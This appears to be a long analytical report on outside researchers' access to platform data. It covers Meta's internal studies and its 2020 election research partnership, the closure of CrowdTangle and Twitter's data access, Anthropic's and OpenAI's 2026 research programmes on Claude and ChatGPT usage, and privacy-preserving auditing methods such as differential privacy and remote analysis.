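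The surveys were reasonable tools for a product team deciding which problems to investigate next. They also gave Facebook a reason to run better studies, so its response matters more than the percentages. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, documents unsealed in later lawsuits show that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health. The documents also record an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who has linked social media to declining mental health.

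A senior Meta data analyst has since told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal because the leak showed how easily people can misinterpret it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). He has a point, since many readers did take "one in three" to mean one in three of all girls. But publishing the question and the number of girls who answered it would have corrected that misreading. Facebook released two of the slide decks, with its own notes, after the Journal had written about them.

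### The halted study of leaving Facebook

Unlike those surveys, an experiment can test cause and effect, and Meta had run one. In a project called Mercury, its researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who left for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents that school districts quoted in a lawsuit against Meta and other platforms. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the districts' allegation that Meta then stopped further work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result.

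According to The American Bazaar, Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed and the results were inconclusive. The objection about media coverage has some merit, because participants know that they have left Facebook. If they have read that Facebook is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and say that they do, and no placebo exists to control for this. Some of Meta's staff were unconvinced, though. One wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", according to Firstpost.

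The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these quotations, which may leave out sensible reasons for stopping. A completed trial might have resolved more, but in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states, as Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. The settlement ended a trial over whether the company had hidden or played down harm to minors. So no judge in the states' case has weighed the evidence on that question the way Kessler did for tobacco.

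A larger published experiment offers some evidence on whether Mercury's findings were right. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) compared people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. This is a small effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who took the longer break would have the better score about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the longer break made no difference. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which Reason (2025) points out was not statistically significant after the team adjusted for the number of tests it had run.

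The published result is in the same direction as Mercury's and has the same weakness, because the participants also knew what they had given up. It suggests that the Mercury finding was worth following up, but probably not that Facebook was making most of its users miserable. Both studies together would have informed the public better than a leaked extract from one of them. The published study came out because it was part of a joint project in which Meta had promised outside academics not to block their results.

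### The 2020 election studies

Facebook announced that project in August 2020. Fortune (2020) reported that 17 university researchers would study how Facebook and Instagram affected the election, using consenting volunteers. Facebook would cover the costs and pay the volunteers, but the academics would take no money from the company and would not need its approval to publish. They registered their analysis plans before they had any data, as drug companies do with trials.

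Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether Facebook traps people in echo chambers. Among all active American adults on the site, the median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. Posts about politics made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

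The researchers then ran an experiment on 23,377 volunteers. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook pushed like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. Those sources made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% for the other group. This group also saw slightly less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. But surveys showed no measurable change in eight political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The study was large enough to rule out effects bigger than 0.12 standard deviations.

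This is strong evidence that changing the feed in this way, for three months around an election, has little effect on people's opinions. Nyhan and colleagues claim no more than that. Their volunteers had mostly been on Facebook for years, and an experiment that begins in September 2020 can't undo or measure any effect the site had on them before then. The researchers also reduced like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and increasing it might have had a larger effect.

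A second experiment, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, replaced Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms with a feed that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but that their political attitudes again barely changed.

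No outsider could have run either experiment alone, because only Meta can reorder people's feeds.

### "Independence by permission"

The academics had also arranged for an observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings, read drafts and emails, and interviewed people on both sides. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it was "independence by permission" and shouldn't be a model for future work with companies. He explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. His reasons and Nyhan and colleagues' description of their methods together show how the two sides divided control.

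| Control point | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to sample | Weighted the volunteers to resemble Facebook's users | Invited volunteers through their feeds |
| What to ask | Chose the questions and designs | Could refuse on privacy or legal grounds; ruled out tests of newly invented features |
| How to classify answers | Compared users' labels with their survey answers | Supplied the software that labelled users liberal or conservative |
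| Which measure to report | Named the main outcomes in advance | Could advise |
| Who analyses | Wrote the plan and checked the code | Held the raw data, which the academics could not see |
| What to publish | Had the final say on the text | Could not block results, but guided the order of the papers |
| Who can check | Had Wagner observe the work | Deposited data with names removed in a research archive |

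The academics had substantial control over the decisions people usually worry about, such as who writes the conclusions, but Meta had the most influence earlier in the process. The academics could only ask for data they knew about, and former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

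Meta's staff also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these were the papers least likely to show large effects. The first headlines were therefore favourable to Facebook. Wagner also gives an innocent explanation, that experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several sources of data and that leading journals like them. The academics agreed to the order. But the project had planned 17 papers, and Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists only six published by the end of 2024, a gap long enough for the first papers to shape opinion for years.

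The safeguards did not cover what Meta said about the papers. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The journal *Science*, which had published three of the first four papers, objected to this reading. Wagner agreed with the objection, pointing out that no serious researcher blames social media alone. *Science* had itself caused a separate dispute by presenting the papers under the headline "Wired to Split", according to Columbia Journalism Review.

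In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". They had a good deal of intellectual independence, but they can't have had full operational independence, because they needed Meta's staff to get anything out of the raw data.

### Emergency changes to the feed

A company can change its platform during a study even if the researchers have preregistered their plan. Around the November 2020 election, while the experiments were still running, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its feed, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess's study compared a chronological feed with the ordinary algorithm, so the changes altered the feed its comparison group saw, but the paper didn't report them.

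Guess's team found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, suggest that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of this difference. In a year of data on news links, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views dropped by about 24% from early November 2020 to early March 2021.

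The changes could have affected about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut untrustworthy content by 24% on those days, the average over the whole experiment would be about 13% lower than under the normal algorithm. By this rough calculation, the algorithmic feed without the changes would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41%. So the normal algorithm probably did filter out some untrustworthy sources, though less well than the paper implied. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the amount of false news in circulation was changing after the election.

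Guess and his co-authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. They stood by their overall conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Their reply is a fair defence of the finding on attitudes, which Bagchi and colleagues did not retest, but a weaker defence of a sentence about what "social media algorithms" do, because most readers would take that phrase to mean the algorithms platforms normally use.

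Meta said that it had been open about the changes. Wagner recalled that the company had announced them publicly but that the research team had not discussed them much. Nothing suggests that Meta made them to improve the study's results, and the election gave it another reason to make them. But Bagchi and colleagues note that a platform could change its algorithm to improve a study's results, because it doesn't have to register such changes. A public register of changes to feeds and AI models would let researchers notice them.

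Bagchi and colleagues could make this criticism because they had access to the links dataset that Facebook had created for Social Science One. They had a data-sharing agreement with Meta, but the company did not oversee or review their study. Despite its early faults, the dataset let outsiders test a result that Meta's own staff had helped produce.

In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger considers the project the best work of its kind but argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such experiments. When the first papers appeared in July 2023, the feeds they described were nearly three years old.

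### How researchers lost their tools

Other researchers tried to avoid asking for permission. At New York University, the Ad Observatory recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Shortly before the 2020 election, Facebook demanded that the team stop, and on 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts. Facebook said the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and links to profiles, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*. The researchers answered that the extension took data only from people who had agreed, and removed anything that could identify them. One of them, Laura Edelson, said Facebook disabled the accounts hours after the team told the company it was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol, according to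 Flux (2021).

After Cambridge Analytica, Facebook had good reason to be nervous about academics collecting data through software. But it also said that its ban was in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. Two days later Levine (2021), the agency's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the order allowed exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest" (*Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). Facebook had by then conceded that the order did not require the ban. Privacy may still have been its real motive, but it had misdescribed the order.

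Edelson said the ban also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project. So even research on donated data can depend on whether a company tolerates it.

CrowdTangle was a more official tool. Meta owned it and let journalists and researchers use it to see which public posts were doing well. Reporters used it to publish daily lists of the top links on Facebook, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Facebook objected that CrowdTangle counted likes, comments and shares, whereas most people look at posts without reacting to them. Social Media Today reports that the company issued the Widely Viewed Content Report to counter the impression the lists gave. Both measures are legitimate, and views are the better measure of what people see. But Facebook compiled the report itself, whereas outsiders could search CrowdTangle.

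In 2021 Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team and stopped admitting new users. It closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a presidential election and despite protests from researchers. Meta says its replacement, the Content Library, offers high-quality data with stricter privacy and security. Applicants must come from academic or non-profit institutions, which excludes many journalists. An investigation described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta is getting rid of CrowdTangle* found the new tool less transparent and harder to access. Rebekah Tromble, one of the academics on the 2020 project, thought the library could become powerful but said Meta has a record of "making big promises to researchers" and then backtracking (Scire, 2024).

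Twitter, now X, used to let approved academics download up to 10 million posts a month for free through its data interface. In 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, it ended free access for research, and its new basic plan charged $100 a month for 10,000 posts. For a university team that needed millions of posts, this had much the same effect as a ban. X may simply have wanted the revenue, since its posts had become valuable for training AI models.

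Research had already skewed toward Twitter because scholars could get its data. Nyhan and colleagues note that earlier studies of what people see on social media focused on Twitter, although only 23% of Americans used it. Scholars later lost much of their access to Twitter's data too.

A tool can stop being useful if the company leaves it open but stops updating it. When Bagchi and colleagues published their criticism in September 2024, Facebook had not updated the links dataset since 2022, so they couldn't use it to see how the feed was treating misinformation before the 2024 election.

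## Two developer programmes for outside researchers

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each opened some of their data to outside researchers, on terms the companies wrote. In Anthropic's spring pilot, three research teams wrote questions about Claude conversations, Claude answered them, and the teams received the totals. Anthropic published the first results on 26 August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). OpenAI opened applications in June for its Economic Research Exchange, which pays academics to study the economics of AI with data on how people use OpenAI's products.

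Outsiders know much more about Anthropic's pilot than about OpenAI's programme. Anthropic has published a detailed account of the procedure and the totals it gave the researchers. OpenAI has published its terms and a list of researchers, but no results yet.

### Who decided what

Anthropic's partners were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company wanted expertise it lacked, and picked teams it already knew and trusted to cope with "the rough edges of a pilot". Picking familiar teams is a sensible way to start, but it would probably exclude a team on bad terms with Anthropic.

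Each team drafted its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped adapt them for Anthropic Insights, the company's tool for turning conversations into counts. The teams tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and could then revise them once more. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final questions before the company ran them on about 250,000 conversations per team. Anthropic's staff read every result before passing it on to the teams, which then had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft.

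OpenAI held an open competition instead. In its call, OpenAI (2026) asked for proposals of up to three pages by 5 July, and a month later it announced 14 projects. Researchers OpenAI had never met could apply, but it judged proposals partly by how well they fitted its economists' priorities.

| Control point | Anthropic's pilot | OpenAI's Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to sample | Anthropic drew the samples, from consumers only | Researchers request data; OpenAI approves the request |
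| What to ask | Partners chose, subject to legal and privacy review | Researchers propose; OpenAI selects |
| How to classify answers | Partners wrote the categories; Claude applied them | Not stated, but researchers can't see conversations |
| Which measure to report | Partners chose | Researchers choose, within a scope agreed in advance |
| Who analyses | Partners, using totals | The researcher or a paid assistant |
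| What to publish | Partners decide; Anthropic can object on four grounds | Researchers "coordinate" publication with OpenAI |
| Who can check | Anyone can download the totals | Data are under a non-disclosure agreement |

Anthropic kept the most control over the first of these. It left out all Team, Enterprise and API users, as it had in the first edition of its Economic Index. METR's sample came from Claude Code and included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The Exchange could be broader, since OpenAI asks applicants whether they need data from ChatGPT, the API, Codex or another product.

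### What the Stanford team found

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the only full paper from the pilot so far. The researchers studied 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. They wrote 15 questions for Claude, on subjects such as how much was at stake in a task, how much control the user kept, and what went wrong.

Claude sorted tasks into four tiers by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage a mistake would do. The tiers ranged from "ephemeral" (such as private notes) to "high-stakes" (such as a contract with legal liability). Claude rated 44% of tasks "consequential", the second-highest tier, and 12% high-stakes. It rated about 24% of conversations about legal and financial matters high-stakes.

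About 37% of all Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, though Anthropic told readers that "over half of Claude conversations" did. Anthropic's figure of 56% is a share of only the 66% of conversations that had a task to assess, and 0.56 × 0.66 is about 0.37. Results from a separate question support this reading. High-stakes tasks appeared in 7.8% of all conversations, which is close to 12% of 66%.

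Two of the paper's other headline figures also look different as shares of all conversations.

| Finding | Reported share | What it is a share of | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential or high-stakes work | 56% | Conversations with a task to assess | 37% |
| Claude teaches the user something | 67% | Conversations in which the user was trying to learn | 47% |
| User actively tries to fix a problem | 78.7% | Conversations in which something went wrong | 39% |

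Shao and colleagues state the correct denominator for the first figure in their introduction, but their abstract gives the second simply as 67% "of conversations". They had no commercial motive for this error, so Anthropic's may also be innocent. Still, Anthropic could check the researchers' papers for accuracy, and its account of the agreements doesn't mention a right for the researchers to check its summaries. Meta's election project gave researchers no such right, which let Nick Clegg present his own interpretation of the results.

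The finding most relevant to jobs is that people led the work in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18%. The latter share was 59% for making slide decks and 5% for personal medical guidance. Anthropic summarised the findings by saying that people "set the direction". But to classify those 72% of conversations, Claude chose the option "AI agent requires human input to successfully complete the task". Almost any task on a chat site requires human input, because the user has to type a request first. The option's wording may therefore account for much of the 72%.

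Anthropic's own index classified 45% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as automation. The two studies used different definitions and covered different months, so they don't contradict each other. But a minister who asks how often people hand work over to Claude could be told 18% or 45%, both based on consumer chats on the same website. Neither figure covers Anthropic's agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and Shao and colleagues point out that agents make up a large and growing share of AI use for work.

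Another result is hard to interpret because the researchers saw none of the conversations. Users reworked Claude's answers in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks but 52% of those about high-stakes ones. They mainly asked for explanations in 11% of the first group and 21% of the second. In their results section, Shao and colleagues suggest that people scrutinise Claude most closely when the stakes are highest. In their conclusion, they warn that the same pattern could weaken human oversight "precisely where it matters most". Someone who read fifty of these conversations could probably tell which interpretation fits better.

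The paper also includes findings that are unflattering to Claude. Something went wrong in about half of all conversations, and in 39% of those cases the problem came from the model alone, compared with 19% from the user alone. In the rest, a vague request and a misreading by Claude made each other worse. A Stanford grant paid for the study, and the team states that the conclusions are its own. Anthropic seems to have kept its promise not to interfere with unwelcome results in this case.

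### Early results from Oxford and METR

The Oxford team is studying how people feel while they use Claude. In the early results Anthropic reports, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. They were more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric. The overall pattern of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled the one a separate study found in everyday web browsing.

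These are correlations, and a cheerful user may well draw warmer replies. The measurement is also a problem, because Claude judged both sides of each conversation. If it tends to describe a whole exchange as pleasant or unpleasant, its ratings of the user and of itself will agree even when the user's feelings had little to do with Claude's tone. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that the accuracy figures in its original paper on the tool cover only the topics of conversations. That paper did not validate questions about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour, which the Oxford study depends on.

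METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. Claude guesses how long a task would have taken without AI, and METR compares that guess with how long the task took with Claude Code. The sample spans the release of a new Claude model, so METR can compare the old model with the new one. In its preliminary findings, newer models save considerably more time.

METR had tried a similar method on 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff. METR (2026) estimated that they finished tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as an experienced engineer would have without AI. It treated these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people give AI the tasks it is good at and use it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. They also still have to do work that AI doesn't speed up. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours'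 worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.

METR could also check the results of that earlier study against human estimates. Five staff members estimated the times for 34 sessions, and the AI judge's estimates were usually longer than theirs. When METR asked several staff how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, every answer was below the method's estimate.

METR could not question Claude's users in the pilot, so it compared Claude's guesses with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, which supports Claude's ranking of tasks by length but not its estimates of how much time was saved. If Claude guessed exactly twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect, but every estimate of time saved would be too high. This would matter less in a comparison between two models, because the same exaggeration would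 affect both, unless people also gave the newer model different kinds of task.

Anthropic's own economists had studied a similar subject in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The company put them in touch with METR and believes that this improved both studies. It probably did, but because the two teams shared information, any agreement between their findings would not be fully independent.

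In early December, Anthropic's announcement still described the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished. METR's *Notes*, a list of its less formal publications, had nothing from the pilot by mid-November. So for more than three months, readers have had only a few sentences about each study, written by Anthropic, and the totals it released for all three.

### Labels that nobody could check

Anthropic gave its partners a guide to how its tool can mislead them. For example, if researchers ask for every user's attitude to running, Claude will supply one even for conversations that have nothing to do with running. It might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because reading is a stationary activity. Likewise, if researchers ask what Claude did wrong, it will report a fault even where there was none. Anthropic therefore advises them to include a "nothing notable" option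 or to filter the conversations first.

The tool also tends to overstate harm. Claude names the clusters, which are groups of similar answers, under instructions that names describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". In Anthropic's examples, ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats can be labelled "overconfidence". Anthropic strongly advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is.

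Anthropic's advice not to count harms is sound here, because anyone can read the instruction that causes the problem, but it also benefits the company. Claude would presumably answer just as readily if someone asked how it had helped each user. Anthropic's warning about forced answers covers such questions in principle, but its advice about drawing conclusions singles out harms.

Even multiple-choice questions, which Anthropic recommends for measuring how common something is, depend heavily on their wording. Shao and colleagues asked how politely users addressed Claude, and 81.5% came out as "blunt" and 11.6% as "neutral". Their definition of blunt includes "no softening language", while a neutral user "omits conventional politeness markers". These definitions are hard to tell apart, and a slightly different one could have moved most of Claude's users from one category to the other.

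The Stanford team tested each question on ten WildChat conversations, comparing Claude's answers with their own. Claude was right 56% of the time at first. The team rewrote the questions until Claude got all ten right, but ten conversations is a very small sample, and they were the same ones the team had used to fix the questions. Even on ten new conversations, a question that Claude answers correctly only 75% of the time would get a perfect score about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

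They then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured the spread of the answers by normalised entropy. This is *H* / log *K*, where *K* is the number of possible answers, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, and *pᵢ* is the share of conversations that get answer *i*. It is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. The four questions they report in detail scored between 0.75 and 0.80. These scores show that the questions divided the conversations into several sizeable groups, but not that the conversations were in the right groups, since a program that picked answers at random would score close to 1.

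Nobody then compared the answers with the Claude conversations. The researchers never had access to the conversations, and Anthropic's staff don't read them when they use the tool for research. Anthropic's teams normally make up for this by refining a question over several weeks, but the researchers couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Testing questions on WildChat was a poor substitute, since it contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on the real data.

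Anthropic could at least have done some limited validation. Its staff could have checked some of the answers against conversations on which users had sent feedback, as they did for the first edition of the Economic Index, and published how often they disagreed with Claude.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted or removed 1.9% of Stanford's clusters, 3.33% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's. These clusters covered between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. Anthropic says it shared most of the evidence of people misusing Claude, but withheld descriptions of how they had got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a short reason for each redaction or removal.

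This limit is reasonable, because a published list of successful ways to get round Claude's safeguards would help other people use them. But the same information is evidence of how well the safeguards work, and Anthropic has a stake in that. One outsider bound by confidentiality could read the removed clusters and check that they fit the description.

According to the announcement, the share affected in each study was less than 5%. That figure excludes an entire question that Anthropic dropped from Oxford's results, as a footnote in the appendix explains. The company "strongly suspected" that the question's wording had made Claude write misleading descriptions. This is plausible, since wording can easily have that effect, and Anthropic disclosed the decision. But the appendix includes neither the question nor the answers, so readers can't tell whether the results were wrong or merely embarrassing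 to Anthropic. Anthropic could publish the wording without risking privacy, and could run a corrected version on a new sample.

### The privacy test

Before publishing the totals, Anthropic commissioned specialists at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab to try to identify users from them. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available.

Anthropic also wrote a threat model, which is a description of the attacks a system should withstand. It names four kinds of harm:

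- linking a particular person to their use of Claude
- learning something sensitive about an identifiable person
- learning something about members of a small group, such as a local congregation
- exposing an organisation's secrets, such as an unannounced product

The imagined attacker is a competent outsider with access to the released data, the public web, and the best AI models. This definition follows the "motivated intruder" test used by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office.

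By Anthropic's account, the Imperial team identified nobody and found no breach of the threat model. The team did find that when many unrelated people use the same software with Claude, the description of their cluster can repeat distinctive phrases from that software. It used such phrases to link one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project. It couldn't connect the project to any person or organisation, so Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic plans to make Claude's descriptions less likely to copy such phrases, and to try the team's method itself before future releases.

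The test is good evidence that the published totals are safe, although two weeks is short and Anthropic chose which attacks counted. The team didn't examine how Anthropic stores conversations or what an employee could do with them.

Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users in a cluster substantially, which would protect users further but hide rare problems. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. A kind of conversation that rare would appear about 175 times in a sample of 250,000, so researchers would never see it if Anthropic required at least 200 users per cluster.

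### OpenAI's terms

The Exchange pays each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor. A six-month project would receive $70,000 and a year-long one $115,000. Meta's election project was stricter, because the academics took no money from the company. Anthropic paid for the computing in its pilot and mentions no grants in its account of the programme.

OpenAI supplies data under a non-disclosure agreement and rules out sharing conversations "under any circumstances". Researchers have to share intermediate findings with its economists and attend periodic discussions. They must also list in advance which analyses are in and out of scope. The list could work as a form of registration if OpenAI published it. Without publication, it could discourage researchers from following up something unexpected.

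The call for proposals covers difficult subjects, including which occupations are losing work to AI, who is failing to benefit, and whether AI concentrates market power. Research on market power could produce awkward findings about OpenAI itself. Given the dispute over whether OpenAI avoids research on economic harm, including these subjects is a good sign, but which projects the company chose and whether their results are published matter more.

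When it launched the programme, OpenAI (2026) invited specialists in fields including labour, productivity, education, public finance, development and inequality. The 14 projects involve 19 researchers, among them Anders Humlum, a labour economist at the University of Chicago, and Edward Miguel, a development economist at Berkeley. OpenAI's list gives the researchers' universities, but no project titles or findings. The lack of findings means little so far, since OpenAI announced the group only in August and expects many projects to take six months or more.

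The same page lists economists in residence, professors who work part-time on OpenAI's own team, and visiting graduate students. Readers of their studies will need to know which arrangement each author had, because they can't learn this from a university's name on a paper.

The Exchange could be much more informative than Anthropic's pilot in one respect, because researchers may be able to link their own data to OpenAI's usage data. OpenAI gives priority to researchers with unusual data and asks on its application form whether they need such a link. An economist with payroll records for every region of a country could test whether firms hired fewer young people where ChatGPT use grew fastest. Anthropic's three partners couldn't run a similar test with totals from a single sample of chats.

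### How far the review rights reach

Anthropic could ask its pilot partners for changes on four grounds: users' privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Its agreements explicitly allow partners to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. Anthropic reports that it asked only for some corrections to how the researchers described its tool.

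OpenAI promises researchers independence in design and analysis, but says it will coordinate publication with them to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The last is the most worrying. OpenAI could use it to ask for a sentence explaining that ChatGPT's users aren't typical of all workers, which would improve most papers, but could also use it to ask that a finding about lost jobs come after three pages on productivity. The call for proposals doesn't specify who decides if OpenAI and a researcher disagree, or how long a review may take.

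OpenAI describes these terms as preliminary, and the contracts that researchers sign may be more generous. If they are, OpenAI could easily say so. It would lose little by publishing a promise that researchers have the final word, with a deadline for the company's comments, unless it meant to use the power it was giving up.

Anthropic's grounds are narrower as written, but "confidential information" can cover a lot. Anthropic cited confidentiality as the reason for the heavy cuts to METR's November assessment of its research. The pilot's subject was much less sensitive, because competitors learn little from how consumers use a chat site. The pilot's smooth review is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would handle a study of its business customers, whose use of Claude matters more to its revenue and to the debate about jobs.

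Michael Wagner's complaint about Meta's election project, that it offered "independence by permission", applies to both programmes. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that proper oversight needs outsiders who ask their own questions. It also found the pilot slow and expensive, and hasn't yet decided how far to expand it. Researchers can express interest through a form, but Anthropic does not have to accept any of them.

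METR has the most to lose if Anthropic withdraws its permission. Besides taking part in the pilot, it has reviewed several of the company's risk reports, and in October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR could meet both conditions and still hesitate to publish a harsh paper about Claude Code while its team had that access.

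## Auditing usage data without reading conversations

The researchers in Anthropic's pilot could not check their totals against the underlying conversations. Computer scientists have developed several methods for privacy-preserving audits, in which an outside auditor checks a company's data without learning anything about identifiable users. Some of these methods let outsiders run their own analyses, and the strongest can prove which program produced a result. None of them alone shows that the company supplied complete and unaltered records.

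### Adding noise to published counts

Differential privacy limits how much a published figure can reveal about any one person. The company adds enough random noise to the figure that the result would be almost as likely if that person had never used the product. Formally, if two datasets *D* and *D′* differ by one person, then for any set of possible results *S*, the probability of getting a result in *S* from *D* must be at most *e*^ε times the probability from *D′*. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is. At ε = 0.1, *e*^ε is about 1.105, so one person's presence can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

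For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero with a sharp peak. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one user can change the count. If each user is counted once, Δ is 1, and an ε of 0.1 gives a scale of 10. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 14.

| True count | Typical error | Where 95% of published counts would fall |
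|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.07% | 19,970 to 20,030 |
| 175 | 8% | 145 to 205 |
| 30 | 47% | 0 to 60 |

The middle row matches the earlier estimate for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania. A minimum group size of 200 would hide that group, while adding noise would leave a usable count, so noise can be the better protection when measuring rare harms. But noise protects only numbers, and a company that also publishes written descriptions of each group still has to keep personal details out of them.

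Heavy users require more noise. If one person can contribute 50 conversations, Δ is 50 and the standard deviation rises to about 707. The company can instead count at most five conversations per user, but this would undercount conversations from people who talk to a chatbot all day, who may be the people a mental-health researcher most wants to study.

Each further question also weakens the guarantee, because the epsilons add up. A hundred questions at 0.1 each give a total of 10, and *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000, which is too high a limit to protect much. Whoever holds the data therefore sets a total "privacy budget", and researchers use some of it with each question. A company that set a very small budget could make findings about small groups impossible to distinguish from the noise, and it could cite privacy as a respectable reason.

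Facebook used differential privacy, which adds random noise, for the link data it gave to Social Science One. The noise matters little to a researcher who adds up many counts, because the errors partly cancel. If the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 14, the sum of 1,000 counts of 30 would typically be off by about 450 out of 30,000, or 1.5%. Facebook's data also omitted about half its US users, a more serious error that adding up more links would not have reduced.

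Noise can make such an error harder to notice, since researchers expect the figures to be slightly wrong. The best protection is for the company to publish the scale of the noise, so that researchers can work out how large a mismatch the noise could cause and ask about anything larger.

### Sending the code to the data

In remote analysis, a researcher sends code to the company and gets back only the results. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes free software for this called PySyft. Beers and Toner (2025) describe how it works in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. The company loads its data onto a secure server and gives the researcher mock data to practise on. The researcher writes the code and submits it with an explanation of what it is meant to find out. If the company approves, the code runs on the real data and the researcher receives the results.

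The best-known trial came out of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. The trial ended in November 2023 and let four outside researchers send queries to LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website. OpenDP, whose privacy software the researchers used, explains that LinkedIn made about 70 million rows of data available, each representing the top post in someone's feed during one session. LinkedIn set a privacy budget for the queries, while Dailymotion's staff approved each query by hand.

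OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. It also reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread content more evenly. Outsiders can't normally study these systems.

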